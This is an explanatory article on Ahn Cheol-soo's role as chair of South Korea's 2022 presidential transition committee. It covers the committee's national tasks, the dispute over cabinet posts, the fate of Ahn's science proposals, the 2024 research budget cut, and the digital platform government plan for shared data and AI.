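# Ahn Cheol-soo as chair of South Korea's 2022 presidential transition committee: plans for science, digital government and AI

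## How Ahn came to chair the committee and what the post allowed him to decide

Ahn Cheol-soo is a South Korean physician, software entrepreneur and politician. In the spring of 2022 he chaired President-elect Yoon Suk-yeol's transition committee, the temporary body that prepares a new president's government. Between 18 March and 6 May the committee wrote 110 policy goals, which it called national tasks. They ranged from housing to missile defence and included a new research policy, goals for artificial intelligence and a "digital platform government" that was to link the state's data on a single platform. Yoon took office on 10 May 2022 and governed until the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025.

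How much of the programme was Ahn's depends partly on what the chair of a transition committee can decide. The fullest record is the white paper by the committee (제20대 대통령직인수위원회), *겸손하게 국민의 뜻을 받들겠습니다* ("We will humbly uphold the will of the people"), published on 3 June 2022 with Ahn as its publisher. It is useful for dates, numbers and procedure, but the committee had an interest in presenting itself and its chair well, and the paper leaves out a public quarrel that Korean reporters covered day by day.

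### The deal of 3 March 2022

Ahn earned a doctorate in medicine at Seoul National University and later an engineering master's and an MBA from the University of Pennsylvania. In 1995 he founded AhnLab, a computer security company, and he chaired its board from 2005 to 2012. Kum, Lee and colleagues report in *Yoon Seok-yeol Appoints Ahn Cheol-soo as Transition Committee Chair* that he then moved through several parties before founding the People's Party in 2020 and leading it into the 2022 presidential election. Kim writes in *'Distinct Approaches' of Yoon and Ahn's Science and Technology Pledges* that he took pride in being a "science and technology president".

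He had also left earlier races before election day. He stood aside for other candidates in the 2011 Seoul mayoral election and the 2012 presidential election, and in 2021 he lost a poll to choose a single opposition candidate for mayor. Nam (2022), in *Ahn pulls out of race with eye on coalition government with Yoon*, counted 2022 as the fourth time. Ahn's support had peaked at 15 percent early that year and then fallen to single digits, while Yoon, the candidate of the conservative People Power Party, ran level with Lee Jae-myung of the ruling Democratic Party. Ahn lost his bargaining power as a result. In January and early February, surveys had shown that voters preferred him to Yoon as a joint candidate. By March Yoon had the better chance of winning even without him, and Nam saw no conditions attached to the withdrawal.

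The two men announced their agreement on 3 March, six days before the vote. They promised a joint government, a merger of their parties after the election and a transition committee where experts from both sides would combine their policies. Geum and Park report in *Yoon Seok-yeol and Ahn Cheol-soo Promise 'National Unity Government'* that they also meant to discuss appointments together, including how to divide the ministries. Ahn told reporters that the committee would estimate the cost of the pledges and check whether a government could carry them out. The declaration included the phrase "science and technology-centered nation", which Geum and Park quote in *Yoon Seok-yeol and Ahn Cheol-soo Join Hands*.

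Lee Kwang-jae, who ran a group that monitors campaign promises, complained at the time that the haste had produced an electoral alliance instead of a policy coalition. The reported terms support his complaint, since they specified no ministry that would go to Ahn's party and no pledge of Ahn's that Yoon would adopt.

### The committee and its powers

Yoon won by less than one percentage point and named Ahn as chair on 13 March. The law on presidential transitions gives the transition powers to the president-elect, who holds them until the day before the term begins. Under the same law, the committee examines the government's organisation and spending, drafts the new policy direction and national tasks, and prepares the inauguration, but it cannot pass laws or run ministries.

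Ahn described his role similarly the day after his appointment. When reporters asked whether Yoon's pledge to abolish the gender ministry still stood, Ahn said he would put forward several options and Yoon would make the final decision, according to Kang in *Yoon administration to focus on restoring fairness, democracy*.

The committee had 24 members besides the chair and vice-chair, and 185 people in all. According to the white paper, 64 of the expert and working-level staff came from party and campaign organisations, 60 from ministries and 33 from outside. Seven subcommittees each covered a group of ministries: planning and coordination, foreign affairs and security, political and judicial affairs, two for the economy, science and education, and welfare and culture. Their lead members met about four times a week to debate unresolved questions and reported the results to their teams. Ahn,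 or sometimes Yoon, chaired these meetings. Ahn also chaired a weekly plenary meeting of all members, which reviewed progress on the national tasks. His own office had a staff of four.

### From ministry briefings to national tasks

The planning and coordination subcommittee ran the drafting. Na, Lee and Kwon reported in *Ahn Cheol-soo "Chu Kyung-ho, Lee Tae-gyu, Choi Jong-hak Appointed"* that Ahn himself announced its three members on 14 March. Choo Kyung-ho, a lawmaker from Yoon's party, took economic policy. Lee Tae-gyu, a People's Party lawmaker close to Ahn, took everything else, and Choi Jong-hak, a professor of accounting, was to look over the national finances.

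The committee's work began with briefings from 22 to 30 March, in which ministries and agencies reported to the subcommittees. Each briefing followed a fixed template that covered an assessment of the past five years' main policies, current problems and risks, a plan for carrying out Yoon's campaign pledges and, last, any further tasks. The Ministry of Science and ICT and the Ministry of the Interior and Safety both reported on 24 March. The template had no heading for Ahn's pledges, which would have had to come in under "further tasks" or through people inside the subcommittees.

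On 28 March the drafters handed out guidelines for writing national tasks, and within two days each subcommittee had submitted its candidate tasks. The planning subcommittee turned these into a first draft, which went before a plenary meeting under Ahn on 4 April. For the second draft, the planning subcommittee arranged the tasks under six national goals and twenty "promises to the people" and settled disputes between subcommittees. The finance ministry checked what the tasks would require in money, the interior ministry in government organisation, and the Ministry of Government Legislation in changes to the law. The third draft, with 110 tasks, reached Ahn on 25 April and Yoon on 26 April. After another week of discussion and revision, Yoon received the final version at a plenary meeting on 3 May, and Ahn presented it to the public straight afterwards.

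Each of the 110 national tasks is a statement of what the government intends to do, with an aim, the main measures and the expected effects. The committee listed 520 smaller action items under them. Some needed only a presidential decree, and the Ministry of Government Legislation proposed to handle these as soon as Yoon took office. Others needed new statutes. Lee Jae-myung's party still controlled parliament, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Conservative candidate Yoon Suk-yeol wins South Korean presidency* noted, so a good part of the programme depended on the votes of Yoon's opponents.

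Ahn thus saw the drafts before they went to Yoon for approval, but how much he changed them is harder to establish. The white paper attributes one minor addition to him. After a controversy over senior officials' lavish official residences, he told the drafters to add an item on "transparent and frugal" official housing.

Ahn wanted the committee to select among Yoon's campaign pledges, but the result went against him. At his first press conference he said that about half of the campaign pledges had become policy under Presidents Lee Myung-bak and Park Geun-hye, and 60 percent under Roh Moo-hyun. Moon Jae-in, the outgoing president, had taken office without a transition committee and adopted nearly all of his pledges, and Ahn traced some of Moon's failures to this, as Kang reported. The white paper's chapter on Ahn's office gives the same aim, to sort Yoon's pledges by feasibility and urgency.

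However, a 35-member planning committee, separate from the planning subcommittee, checked what became of the pledges. It was led by Won Hee-ryong, who had run policy for Yoon's campaign, and Yoon had asked it to make sure the pledges got into the programme. It reported that all 213 had become national tasks, 157 unchanged and 56 with amendments. This is the committee's own count, and a pledge could presumably qualify by appearing as one line in a larger task. Even so, keeping every pledge was not the selection Ahn had proposed, and it looks much like the practice for which he had criticised Moon.

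### Who held the other posts

The vice-chair, Kwon Young-se, had led Yoon's election campaign. Na, in *Yoon Appoints Ahn Cheol-soo as Next Government Transition Committee Chair*, took the appointments of Ahn, Won and Kwon to mean that Yoon was honouring Ahn while Yoon and his party kept the lead in practical matters.

The same pattern held in science policy, where Ahn had the strongest claim. Many expected Shin Yong-hyun, a former lawmaker who had helped write Ahn's science pledges, to lead the science and education subcommittee. Yoon gave the post to Park Sung-joong, a lawmaker from his own party with a background in public administration and a senior seat on the National Assembly's science committee. Shin became the transition committee's spokesperson. Kim concluded that people may have been somewhat wrong to expect Ahn to take the lead in science policy.

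One of the subcommittee's three members, Nam Ki-tae, was a materials scientist at Seoul National University whom Ahn's side had recommended. Nam took part in its meetings with companies on AI, data and chips. Ko San, who had once trained as an astronaut and belonged to Ahn's circle, joined one of the economic subcommittees. But Park led the group that turned science proposals into national tasks, and Park's party had its own manifesto to carry out. Shin's post was prominent and kept her busy, with a press briefing every afternoon at two, but it didn't involve overseeing a ministry or writing drafts.

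Yoon also made Ahn chair of the special committee on COVID-19, which dealt with compensation for small businesses as well as medicine and public health. The white paper lists this work first among Ahn's activities. He worked on the compensation plan, pressed for more antiviral pills, visited a hospital, a nursery and a market, and later presented a plan for the new government's first hundred days of COVID policy. He also received diplomats from the United States, China and Britain, toured the Hyundai and Kia research centre, and looked after the staffing of the task force on digital government.

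The same chapter credits him with quick results. On 22 March, for instance, he called for longer repayment terms on small-business loans, and the financial regulator announced them the next day. The timing alone does not show that his call caused the decision, since a regulator seldom prepares such a measure overnight.

### The quarrel over the cabinet

Reporters had named Ahn as a possible prime minister. According to the white paper, he declined early on so as not to burden Yoon, and Yoon chose Han Duck-soo, who had held the office before. Yoon presented his first eight ministerial nominees on 10 April and the rest on 13 and 14 April, filling all 18 posts without choosing anyone from Ahn's side.

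Ahn complained to reporters on 12 April that he had wanted to give advice in his fields of expertise, but "there was no such opportunity" (Lee, *Ahn Cheol-soo*). He said he had recommended people, though the choice was the president-elect's. Lee Tae-gyu had just resigned from the planning subcommittee, and Ahn would say only that his colleague had found the work hard to bear. The resignation came between the first and third drafts of the national tasks and removed Ahn's closest ally from the group writing them.

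On 13 April Ahn stayed away from a dinner with Yoon. The next day he cancelled a visit to Seoul's fire and disaster headquarters and missed a meeting of the COVID-19 committee, which he chaired. *Yoon, Ahn agree to continue efforts to form coalition government* (Nam, 2022) cites sources who said that Ahn had recommended at least four people for the cabinet. He had reportedly hoped above all to propose the minister of science or health.

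Yoon denied that there was a problem, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Suk-yeol*. He said he had taken recommendations from many sides, excluded nobody and explained the procedure to Ahn, who as far as he knew was not displeased. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Both men agreed that Ahn had put names forward, but Ahn's complaint was that nobody had asked for his judgement on posts in his own fields, which Yoon's explanation of the procedure does not address.

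Ahn and Yoon made peace over dinner on 14 April, and Yoon's chief of staff told reporters that both men stood by the coalition. Ahn returned to work the next day. He said that events had damaged the spirit of joint government, but that he would serve out his term and that he and Yoon had agreed to discuss appointments and policy in depth from then on. Yoon had reportedly decided to take account of Ahn's views on science, health and small business. The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon-Ahn Cabinet Appointment Conflict Resolved* (2022) predicted that this would apply to the choice of vice-ministers and heads of public bodies. Every ministry had already been filled, so Yoon had few other posts to offer. One committee official told the paper that the joint government was arguably dead without a single minister from Ahn's side.

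Ahn said on 18 April that he had not objected strongly, but that he felt he owed an apology to the people he had recommended and so "did not work for about a day". He thought it right to respect the president-elect's wishes on the first cabinet, Jeong reported in *Coalition Government Troubles" Criticism, Ahn Cheol-soo Says "First Cabinet Formation Must Respect*.

The white paper's chapter on the chair's office mentions none of this, but its closing assessment touches on it. The chapter concedes that because the committee grew out of a deal between two candidates, it needed an early channel for people from the two parties to talk and reach agreement. The committee started work without fully solving that problem, and the chapter advises any future committee of the same kind to take note. It also concedes that the work lost momentum from the middle of the period on, when committee members became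 cabinet nominees.

The shortness of the transition, the chapter's explanation for the missing channel, can only be part of the reason. Yoon and Ahn had promised on 3 March to discuss appointments together, and a standing meeting would have taken little time to arrange. The deal had left open who would get what, and after the election Yoon no longer needed Ahn's voters.

The parties merged, but the meaning of the coalition remained in dispute. In February 2023 Ahn ran for the leadership of the merged party and spoke of a coalition between himself and Yoon. The president's office objected, and Ahn suspended his campaign events (The Korea Times, *Ahn Cheol-soo suspends campaigning for ruling party chairmanship amid conflict*, 2023).

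## Ahn's science proposals and what became of them

Ahn's campaign pledges on science were mostly about who in government should be in charge of it. He wanted a deputy prime minister for science, a senior science secretary in the president's office, a space agency in Daejeon and a constitutional amendment to raise the standing of science. Yoon agreed that science mattered and that experts should hold senior posts, but he had either a different plan or no stated position on Ahn's specific proposals.

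### A deputy prime minister for science

South Korea had a deputy prime minister for science from 2004 until 2008, when Lee Myung-bak's government merged the science ministry with the education ministry, according to Asia Economy. Scientists had wanted the post back ever since.

Many ministries fund research or regulate its results, and a science minister of equal rank has little authority over the others. According to Kim, Ahn argued that the higher rank of deputy prime minister would help ministries work together and carry policies through. Ahn's adviser Shin Yong-hyun said at a debate on 14 March 2022 that a deputy prime minister could also connect research results to the work of government.

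Yoon said nothing about the post. Kim pointed out that a larger organisation would fit poorly with the small-government position of Yoon's conservative campaign. Yoon had instead promised a presidential science committee of officials and private experts, similar to the "national future strategy committee" that Ahn had also proposed. Such a committee could bring ministries together without changing anyone's rank.

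When Ahn took over the transition committee, he said he would put science first in reorganising the government, as Kang Nahum noted in *Expectations the IT Industry Places on Ahn Cheol-soo*. Three weeks later he announced that there would be no reorganisation for the time being, explaining on 7 April that the economic and diplomatic situation was too grave, according to The Korea Times' *Yoon administration to keep current gov't structure, including gender ministry, for now* (2022). Most of the attention went to the gender ministry, but the decision also left the science ministry at its old rank. Raising it would have required a change in the law, which needed opposition votes. Yoon did not return to the idea.

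Lee Jae-myung, who succeeded Yoon in June 2025, restored the post. His cabinet approved the amended Government Organization Act on 30 September 2025, and the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, began work as deputy prime minister the next day, Asia Economy reported in *Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyunghoon Visits Injured KAIST Researcher*. The science ministry became one of two ministries headed by a deputy prime minister and gained authority to direct other government bodies on AI policy, according to MLex's *South Korea's science ministry upgraded to lead government AI policy* (2025).

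That is close to the power Ahn had asked for, though Lee tied it to AI in particular and MLex traced it to Lee's own campaign pledge. Rank alone may also not be enough. An Junmo, a professor at Korea University, told Asia Economy that the deputy prime minister should mediate when one ministry's AI rules clash with another's plans to promote the technology. He also wanted the deputy prime minister to control about 5 percent of the state research budget directly.

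### A science secretary in the president's office

A senior secretary is the president's chief aide for a policy area. Park Geun-hye had one for science and information technology. Moon Jae-in downgraded the position and kept a science adviser under his policy chief.

On 22 April 2022 Kim reported in *There Is No 'Science' in the Yoon Government Presidential Office* that the draft plan for Yoon's office had five senior secretaries, none of them for science. Science would share a lower-ranking secretary with information technology, and Yoon would also have a special adviser. One person in the field objected that officials tend to give such advisers lower priority because they hold no formal position. The next day the main scientific societies jointly appealed for a senior secretary for science. Kim's *"I Only Trusted Ahn Cheol-soo"... Science and Technology Community Boiling with Frustration*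 describes the disappointment among scientists who had counted on Ahn.

Ahn made the request himself on 23 April, when the science and education subcommittee reported to Yoon. He now asked for a senior secretary for science and education together. Yoo quotes him as saying that the next government's most important job was to find new sources of growth and train people for them, and that the post would be one of the greatest symbols of that aim. Ahn also argued that it would show how Yoon differed from Moon. Yoon answered that he would consider it. Ahn admitted to reporters that he had no authority over the president's office, because Yoon's own secretariat was designing it.

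Ahn's case for this post was weaker than his case for a deputy prime minister because it relied largely on what the post would signal rather than on what its holder could do. That was a weak argument against Yoon's promise of a smaller presidential office.

Ahn's proposed post had been rejected by 27 April. *Ahn's Key Proposal Passed Over Again*, by Baek, reported that Yoon's aides thought the post did not fit the promise, and that some in the committee thought reform of the science and education ministries should come first. Because the committee had postponed reorganising the ministries three weeks earlier, the second reason makes sense only if "reform" meant changes inside the existing ministries.

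Yoon's chief of staff, Jang Je-won, confirmed on 1 May that Yoon would not create the post of science education chief, but said he would consider it if public demand grew. Ahn replied that he would keep raising the matter. He had heard that the presidential office had only about 150 places, and he expected it to expand and add new divisions where needed, according to Kim Se-eun in *Yoon: "No Establishment of Science Education Chief"*.

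Ahn was right about the expansion, but it took 19 months. Yoon's office created the post of senior secretary for science and technology on 30 November 2023, and in January 2024 Yoon gave it to Park Sang-ook, a professor of science studies at Seoul National University. Sarah Kim, in *SNU professor tapped as Yoon's senior secretary for science and technology*, lists four secretaries under Park, for research policy, digital technology, biology and medicine, and future strategic technologies. The job did not include education, so it matched Ahn's campaign pledge better than his request of April 2022.

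Ahn's persistence probably did not bring this about. JoongAng Ilbo's *Presidential office to revive senior science secretary post* describes the decision as part of an overhaul of the president's office after Yoon's party lost a by-election and before the April 2024 parliamentary election. By then Yoon was also facing criticism for cutting the research budget.

### The space agency and the constitution

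Both candidates wanted a single agency for space work, which had been divided among the science ministry, the defence ministry and others. Yoon promised to put it in Sacheon, in South Gyeongsang province, where the aerospace industry is concentrated. Ahn preferred Daejeon because the research institutes are there. The choice was partly about the agency's purpose, since it would presumably lean towards industry in Sacheon and research in Daejeon.

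In national task 79, the committee promised an "aerospace agency" to coordinate the ministries and draw on private expertise, but left its site open. The agency's responsibilities would range from research and security to industry and foreign cooperation. Its name followed Yoon's pledge, though some specialists had wanted an agency for space alone because aviation belonged to the land ministry. The same task included a new launch vehicle, a Korean satellite navigation system and a part in the American-led Artemis programme of Moon missions, all to make South Korea one of the world's seven leading space powers.

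The Korea AeroSpace Administration opened in Sacheon on 27 May 2024. Asia Economy's *'Post-General Election' Major Personnel Changes Expected in Science and Technology*, published only weeks earlier, after the April election, still listed the agency's head among the appointments to come. Ahn did not get his way on the one point about space where he and Yoon had openly disagreed.

Ahn wanted to amend the constitution to reflect the greater importance of science, but Yoon had no particular view on the matter. Amendments need a two-thirds vote in the National Assembly and then a referendum, so Ahn's proposal would have required opposition votes as well as Yoon's interest. The committee did not include it in its science tasks, and the constitution was unchanged when Yoon left office.

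### Ahn's case for a different kind of research

Ahn's fullest statement on how research should change is his foreword to the white paper. He wrote that science is now the economy and the economy is science. The United States and China, he argued, were fighting over technological supremacy and pressing Korea to choose a side. He concluded that Korea needed technologies so far ahead that nobody could follow, a lead Korean policymakers call a "super-gap". He predicted that world-class companies would grow out of these technologies and make Korea the world's fifth economic power.

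Ahn thought the change should begin with how the state audits research. When auditors check whether a project delivered what it promised, a failed project looks like wasted money, so sensible researchers propose only what is sure to work. Ahn wanted auditors to examine the process instead, and not to hold diligent, honest researchers responsible for a failure. He argued that a single daring project that succeeds could provide a living for the whole nation, which would make up for many failures. He did not explain how auditors would tell an honest failure from a badly planned project, which takes more expertise than checking whether a target was met.

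The committee made a similar argument in the white paper's opening chapter on the new government's vision. It wrote that Korea could not develop rockets and space stations with the research system the country had used to copy foreign televisions and cars. It said change had to start with respect for scientists' opinions, and that the state should tolerate failed experiments and let researchers work for long periods without influence from the government of the day.

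The national tasks are more ordinary. Task 74, the redesign of the research system, starts from the "era of 100 trillion won" in national research and development. About 70 percent of that is private spending, a research fellow told Asia Economy, so the government directly controlled only around 30 trillion won. The committee planned to direct more of this money to national problems such as ageing and carbon emissions, and to give companies and regions a larger say. It promised a joint public-private innovation committee, quicker feasibility reviews and better evaluation of projects. It also said the government would keep its research budget at about 5 percent of total state spending.

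In task 75 the committee promised to designate strategic technologies, including semiconductors, quantum technology and space, and to concentrate funding on them until South Korea ranked among the top five science nations. Under task 76, on basic research, the state would "support but not interfere", invest more in projects that researchers proposed themselves, and back scientists throughout their careers. It would also pay for more basic research that served national needs. The committee expected the number of world-leading Korean researchers to double. Task 80 covered research led by the regions.

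The super-gap appears in both Ahn's argument and the programme, and the programme's version may have come from his. The audit reform he wished for in his foreword did not become part of the programme. Task 74 covers project evaluation, research administration and researchers' rights, but there is nothing about audits in it or in the tasks on strategic technologies and basic research. Without a task, no ministry had to report on whether auditors had changed their methods.

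*新정부 ICT 및 과학기술 분야 국정과제 분석* ("Analysis of the new government's national tasks in ICT and science"; 홍, 홍 and 심, 2022), written for a state research institute, compares Yoon's programme with those of earlier governments. It counts ten core tasks on science and information technology, against four under Moon and seven under Park Geun-hye. Moon's government emphasised state research and stronger central direction of science policy, while Yoon's emphasised private research and getting more out of the state's money. Ahn had wanted a deputy prime minister to provide central direction, so on this point the programme of the committee he chaired was further from his campaign than Moon's had been.

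### The research budget of 2024

On 28 June 2023, at a meeting on the national finances, Yoon ordered the science minister, Lee Jong-ho, to reconsider state research from scratch. He spoke of an "R&D cartel" of groups that protected their own interests and called for more work with foreign institutes. The Korea Times (2023) reported that the order came as a surprise because Yoon had always stressed the importance of research. The science ministry withdrew its draft research budget for 2024. The government warned several scientific associations that their support might fall by as much as 70 percent.

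Lee Jong-ho presented the new plan on 22 August. It would cut spending on major research projects by 13.9 percent, from 24.9 to 21.5 trillion won, as Park reported in *Gov't criticized for neglecting future growth by slashing R&D budget* (2023). Total state research spending would fall by 16.6 percent, from 31.1 to 25.9 trillion won.

JoongAng Ilbo called this the first cut since 1991, while the editorial *Careful approach needed for R&D budget* (2023) called it the first since 2016. The editorial was discussing the major projects and JoongAng Ilbo the whole budget, which may explain the difference. Before the cut, the research budget had grown by an average of 17.8 percent a year since 1964, according to the data newsletter 마부뉴스, in *R&D 예산이 삭감됐다는데… 무슨 일이야?* ("They say the R&D budget has been cut… what's going on?"). The newsletter also found that the proposal would cut funding for 41 of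 49 state research institutes, including all 25 in science and technology. The eight that gained were all institutes for economics, the humanities and social science.

The government gave several reasons. Lee Jong-ho said that it was easy to enlarge a budget but hard to change a system, and that complacency and vested interests had grown along with the money. The president's office blamed reckless spending under Moon. Choo Kyung-ho, who had helped draft the national tasks and was by then finance minister, said in October that the state should concentrate on "innovative, longer-term" programmes, according to The Korea Times' *Finance minister calls for R&D budget restructuring to boost efficiency, innovation* (2023).

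Officials also described the change as "selection and focus". They wanted to stop spreading small sums among small businesses and put the money where it led to results. The same budget proposal partly reflected this aim by raising spending on AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and digital platforms by 22.2 percent, to 4.4 trillion won, according to *Korean gov't to cut R&D budget by $3.8bn, expand AI, bio spending* (2023).

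Researchers objected to the method as well as the amount. Asia Economy's *First Science and Engineering Appointment in 11 Years* (2023) reported that at a parliamentary hearing on 1 November, a science and engineering expert spoke on the budget for the first time in about 11 years and warned that last-minute revisions could make spending less efficient. Efficiency was the government's declared reason for the cut. Student leaders at Seoul National University, Yonsei and the science university KAIST had agreed on 7 October to campaign together. The KAIST motion, in KAIST 학부 총학생회's *제2023-10회 전체학생대표자회의 심의안건* (2023) ("Agenda of the tenth student representatives' meeting of 2023"), shows they wanted to extend the protest beyond science departments.

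On 21 December, parliament passed a budget with 26.5 trillion won for research, 14.7 percent less than in 2023, according to Asia Economy's *Next Year's National R&D Budget 26.5 Trillion Won* (2023). This restored about 0.6 trillion of the 5.2 trillion won that the government had proposed to cut.

Two weeks later, on 5 January 2024, Yoon changed course and told scientists that he would "drastically increase" the research budget during his term. Asia Economy's *Calming the Science and Technology Sector, Yoon* interpreted the promise as an attempt to appease them before the April election. In March, Ryu, the science ministry's head of innovation policy, promised to answer researchers' concerns in the 2025 budget, according to Maeil Business Newspaper's *Ministry of Science vows to increase R&D budget in 2025* (2024). In August 2024 the government proposed spending 29.7 trillion won on research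 in 2025. This would reverse most of the fall, though the headline figure was still lower than in 2023.

Defenders of the cut could find considerable support in the 2022 programme. The committee had called for a strategy to decide where research money went and for concentration on chosen technologies. In task 5, on the public finances, it had promised "strong" restructuring of state spending and closer links between a programme's performance and its budget. Moving money from scattered small grants to AI and biotechnology fits a fair reading of these commitments, and the final budget set aside 2.4 trillion won for 12 strategic technologies.

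But selecting among projects does not require a smaller total, and the committee had promised research 5 percent of state spending. State spending for 2024 came to about 657 trillion won, and research received roughly 4 percent of it. At 5 percent, it would have received almost 33 trillion won, over 6 trillion more than it got. The procedure is equally hard to reconcile with the white paper, in which the committee promised research free of political influence and reform that started with the views of scientists. The cut began with a presidential order that made the ministry throw out its own draft.

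The cut also conflicted with Ahn's foreword, in which he wanted the state to tolerate failure for the sake of a rare success. The officials who defended the new budget wanted to fund work that was likely to produce results. Researchers who had seen an institute's funding fall within a few months had good reason to choose safe projects.

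## The 2022 plan for a government run on shared data and AI

The digital platform government was Yoon's idea, and he announced it while Ahn was still running against him. On 2 January 2022 Yoon told reporters that the state would use data to work out what people needed and offer it before they asked. He argued that many people miss out on benefits because they don't know how to claim them.

*Yoon Seok-yeol* (Lee, 2022) lists the main parts of the pledge. One website would handle all government information and applications. A "My AI Portal" would give each citizen an account that used administrative records to find suitable welfare benefits, preventive health care and training. Ten thousand "digital guides" would help people unfamiliar with such services. During an epidemic, ministries would exchange data in a shared online control room, where AI systems would analyse it.

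Ahn attacked Yoon's grasp of the subject in a television debate on 21 February. He asked Yoon what the "digital data economy" was and what its core was. Yoon named fast networks and AI algorithms that could gather and analyse data in the cloud. "That is all hardware," Ahn replied, and Yoon answered that these things needed software too, as Kim reported. Afterwards Ahn called Yoon the most disappointing of the candidates, according to Yoon Seul-gi's report *Ahn Cheol-soo "Yoon Seok-yeol Most Disappointing"*.

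That spring, the Korea Economic Institute in Washington repeated the criticism in *Yoon Suk-yeol and South Korea's Digital Platform*, which said Ahn had caught Yoon failing to tell hardware from software. The exchange does not quite show that, because Yoon had mentioned algorithms, which are software. But Ahn had asked about an economy, and Yoon had described equipment and programs without explaining who would make money from the data or how.

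Ahn gave his own answer ten weeks later, when he presented the finished plan as chair on 2 May. He said that if the state opened its data and companies combined it with their own, a large data industry could develop, with many new businesses and perhaps some "unicorns" (start-ups worth over a billion dollars). Yoo and Lee's *Transition Team* also quotes him as saying that the work would no longer be government-led.

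This commercial side does not appear in Lee's account of the January pledge, so if Ahn influenced the plan's content, it was most likely here. He was not its only advocate, though. The committee's deputy spokesperson had already named an "innovation ecosystem" as one of the plan's three directions on 5 April, and about half of the people who designed the plan came from companies and universities. Ahn's part in the organisation is clearer. He looked after the staffing of the digital platform task force and, according to the committee, dealt with questions about its structure. He also attended its first meeting.

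### How the task force designed the platform

The committee had no obvious candidates to draft the plan when it started. Asia Economy's *Yoon Transition Committee Has No ICT Experts* quoted Ahn Jung-sang, an adviser to the rival Democratic Party, who thought the goal was important but doubted the pledge because, he said, nobody on the committee could write the policy.

On 29 March the committee set up the task force, with 30 members under Koh Jean. Thirteen other experts came from business and universities. The rest represented two public research institutes and seven ministries and agencies, including the science and interior ministries, the privacy regulator and the state auditor. Over the next three weeks 22 government bodies explained their computer projects to the group, and outside experts debated its infrastructure and management.

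South Korea already ranked highly for electronic government, coming second in the United Nations ranking for 2020 and first in the OECD's for 2019. But the task force complained that each office had computerised its own work separately. In 2021, 1,111 public bodies ran 17,060 information systems. The state had opened 148,000 of about 460,000 public datasets, or 32 percent. In finance and welfare, where companies most wanted data, the share was below 20 percent. The task force blamed laws that restricted publication and officials who interpreted those laws cautiously.

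Its remedy was a shared platform with several layers. The bottom layer would be cloud computing and a "data lake", a common store for data from different ministries. Above that, the government would offer its own functions as APIs, connections that let one program use another, along with large AI models. Ministries and companies would then build services on top. Bu reported in *A Presidential Committee to Implement a Digital Platform Government* that Koh also planned a "government app store" for public and private apps by the end of Yoon's term. Oh Jong-hoon, a KAIST professor on the task force, warned that collecting data was useless unless somebody cleaned it so that others could analyse it in real time.

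The task force adopted nine principles for the platform. Four concern the private sector: open data, open standards, joint growth with companies, and a platform able to lead the world market. Another four concern the state's own work. Ministries would stop guarding their data, redesign their procedures, offer services as one government, and base decisions on data and AI. The remaining principle is to protect personal data.

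The plan applies the negative principle to open data, which requires agencies to publish everything that the rules do not expressly exclude. Previously, a company that wanted a dataset had to persuade the agency to release it. Under the plan, an agency that wanted to keep the dataset closed would have to cite an exclusion. The result would depend on the list of exclusions, because ministries could restore the old practice if they could keep adding to it.

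Five key tasks turned the principles into work:

- projects that people would notice quickly
- public services that reach people without an application
- government decisions based on data and AI
- an open platform for companies
- better security

The task force asked citizens, companies and officials for quick project ideas and received 540. Its choices included simpler claims on private medical insurance, local trade data for people opening a shop, and early warnings about global supply chains. Yoo and Lee report that, for companies, it promised to revise laws that kept data closed. It also wanted to loosen the planning and budget rules for public software so that agencies could keep improving a system instead of settling its whole design in advance.

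According to a summary by KCA, a public agency for broadcasting and telecommunications, the roadmap covered Yoon's five-year term. In the first two years the government would pass a special law, build infrastructure and open more data. Construction would continue through the fourth year, and in the fifth the government would refine the platform and sell it abroad. Yoon's campaign had promised to build the whole platform within three years. The task force kept that deadline only for the "frame" of a government-wide platform, so most of the services could come later.

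### A family's claim, before and after

In 2022, a couple with a new baby might qualify for several benefits, but they had to know that the benefits existed. To apply, they might need a certificate from the interior ministry's Government24 website, a tax record from the tax service's Hometax and an application form from the welfare ministry's Bokjiro. Because the sites were separate, the couple could end up entering the same details and submitting the same documents several times, or visiting more than one office.

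Under the plan, registering the birth would trigger a notice telling the parents what they could claim. They would log in once, with a public or private form of identification, and the offices that already held their address and income would share those details. The parents would enter only information the government did not already have. They might not need a government website, because the task force wanted to deliver some services through private apps that people already used.

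MyData would help with records held outside the government by letting a parent tell a hospital or bank to send their records to a service of the parent's choice. The task force wanted to write this right of transfer into law and extend MyData to every industry. A MyData transfer begins with a request from the person concerned, whereas the automatic notice requires an office to look through a family's records before the family has asked for anything.

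### What AI was to do

In the example, AI would match the family's records with the available services. The task force also wanted officials to use AI to track important indicators in real time, spot trouble early and forecast a policy's effects before the government adopted it. Outside developers would get cloud facilities for building and testing services, and computing infrastructure for "super-large AI", the Korean term for very large models.

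Forecasting is the hardest of these uses to get right. KCA pointed out that officials cannot easily act on a prediction if nobody can explain how the system reached it, and that a model can amplify discrimination already present in its data. Such mistakes would also matter more in government than in a shopping app, because people cannot claim their benefits elsewhere.

The national tasks included plans for AI well beyond the platform. 홍 and colleagues found that 46 of the 110 tasks involved science or information technology, including 36 outside the ten core ones. Task 24 told the industry ministry to secure a "super-gap" (a wide lead over rivals) in semiconductors, AI and batteries. Under task 77, the science ministry would fund large and risky AI research projects, develop chips for AI and create a single authority over data policy. The committee's science and education members had discussed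 AI, data and chips with companies in April.

In task 81, the committee promised to train one million people in digital skills. Schools would have to teach software and AI from the primary years, and teachers would get training at each stage of their careers. Companies would design courses that led to jobs there. Task 103, on defence, set dates for combat systems that mix crewed and uncrewed equipment. These would be remote-controlled until 2023, semi-autonomous between 2023 and 2027, and autonomous from 2027.

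홍 and colleagues' summaries of these tasks contain nothing specific on AI safety or regulation, not even for autonomous weapons. The closest items are task 74, which includes assessments of new technology to spot regulatory problems early, and task 77, which leaves online platforms to regulate themselves. The government platform's principle on trustworthy use is about personal data and security. Yoon had promised government-led "AI ethics" in his campaign, according to KEI, but the summaries do not mention it.

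KCA noted that the science ministry had issued ethical standards for AI in December 2020 and, in February 2022, a developers' guide listing 14 requirements for trustworthy systems. The European Commission had proposed binding rules in 2021. KCA argued that the digital platform government should set the example for trustworthy AI, from its construction to its daily operation. The existing guidance could have served as the platform's standards, but the committee made no ministry responsible for applying it.

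### The dispute over who would run it

Yoon had counted the platform among his ten main pledges, and the committee made it national task 11. Several ministries wanted to run it, including the science ministry, which was responsible for AI and telecommunications, and the interior ministry, which ran electronic government and managed public data. Kum and Boo's *Digital Platform Government, Which Ministry Will Take Charge?* reported on 6 May that, according to a committee official, both had argued they could do the job best.

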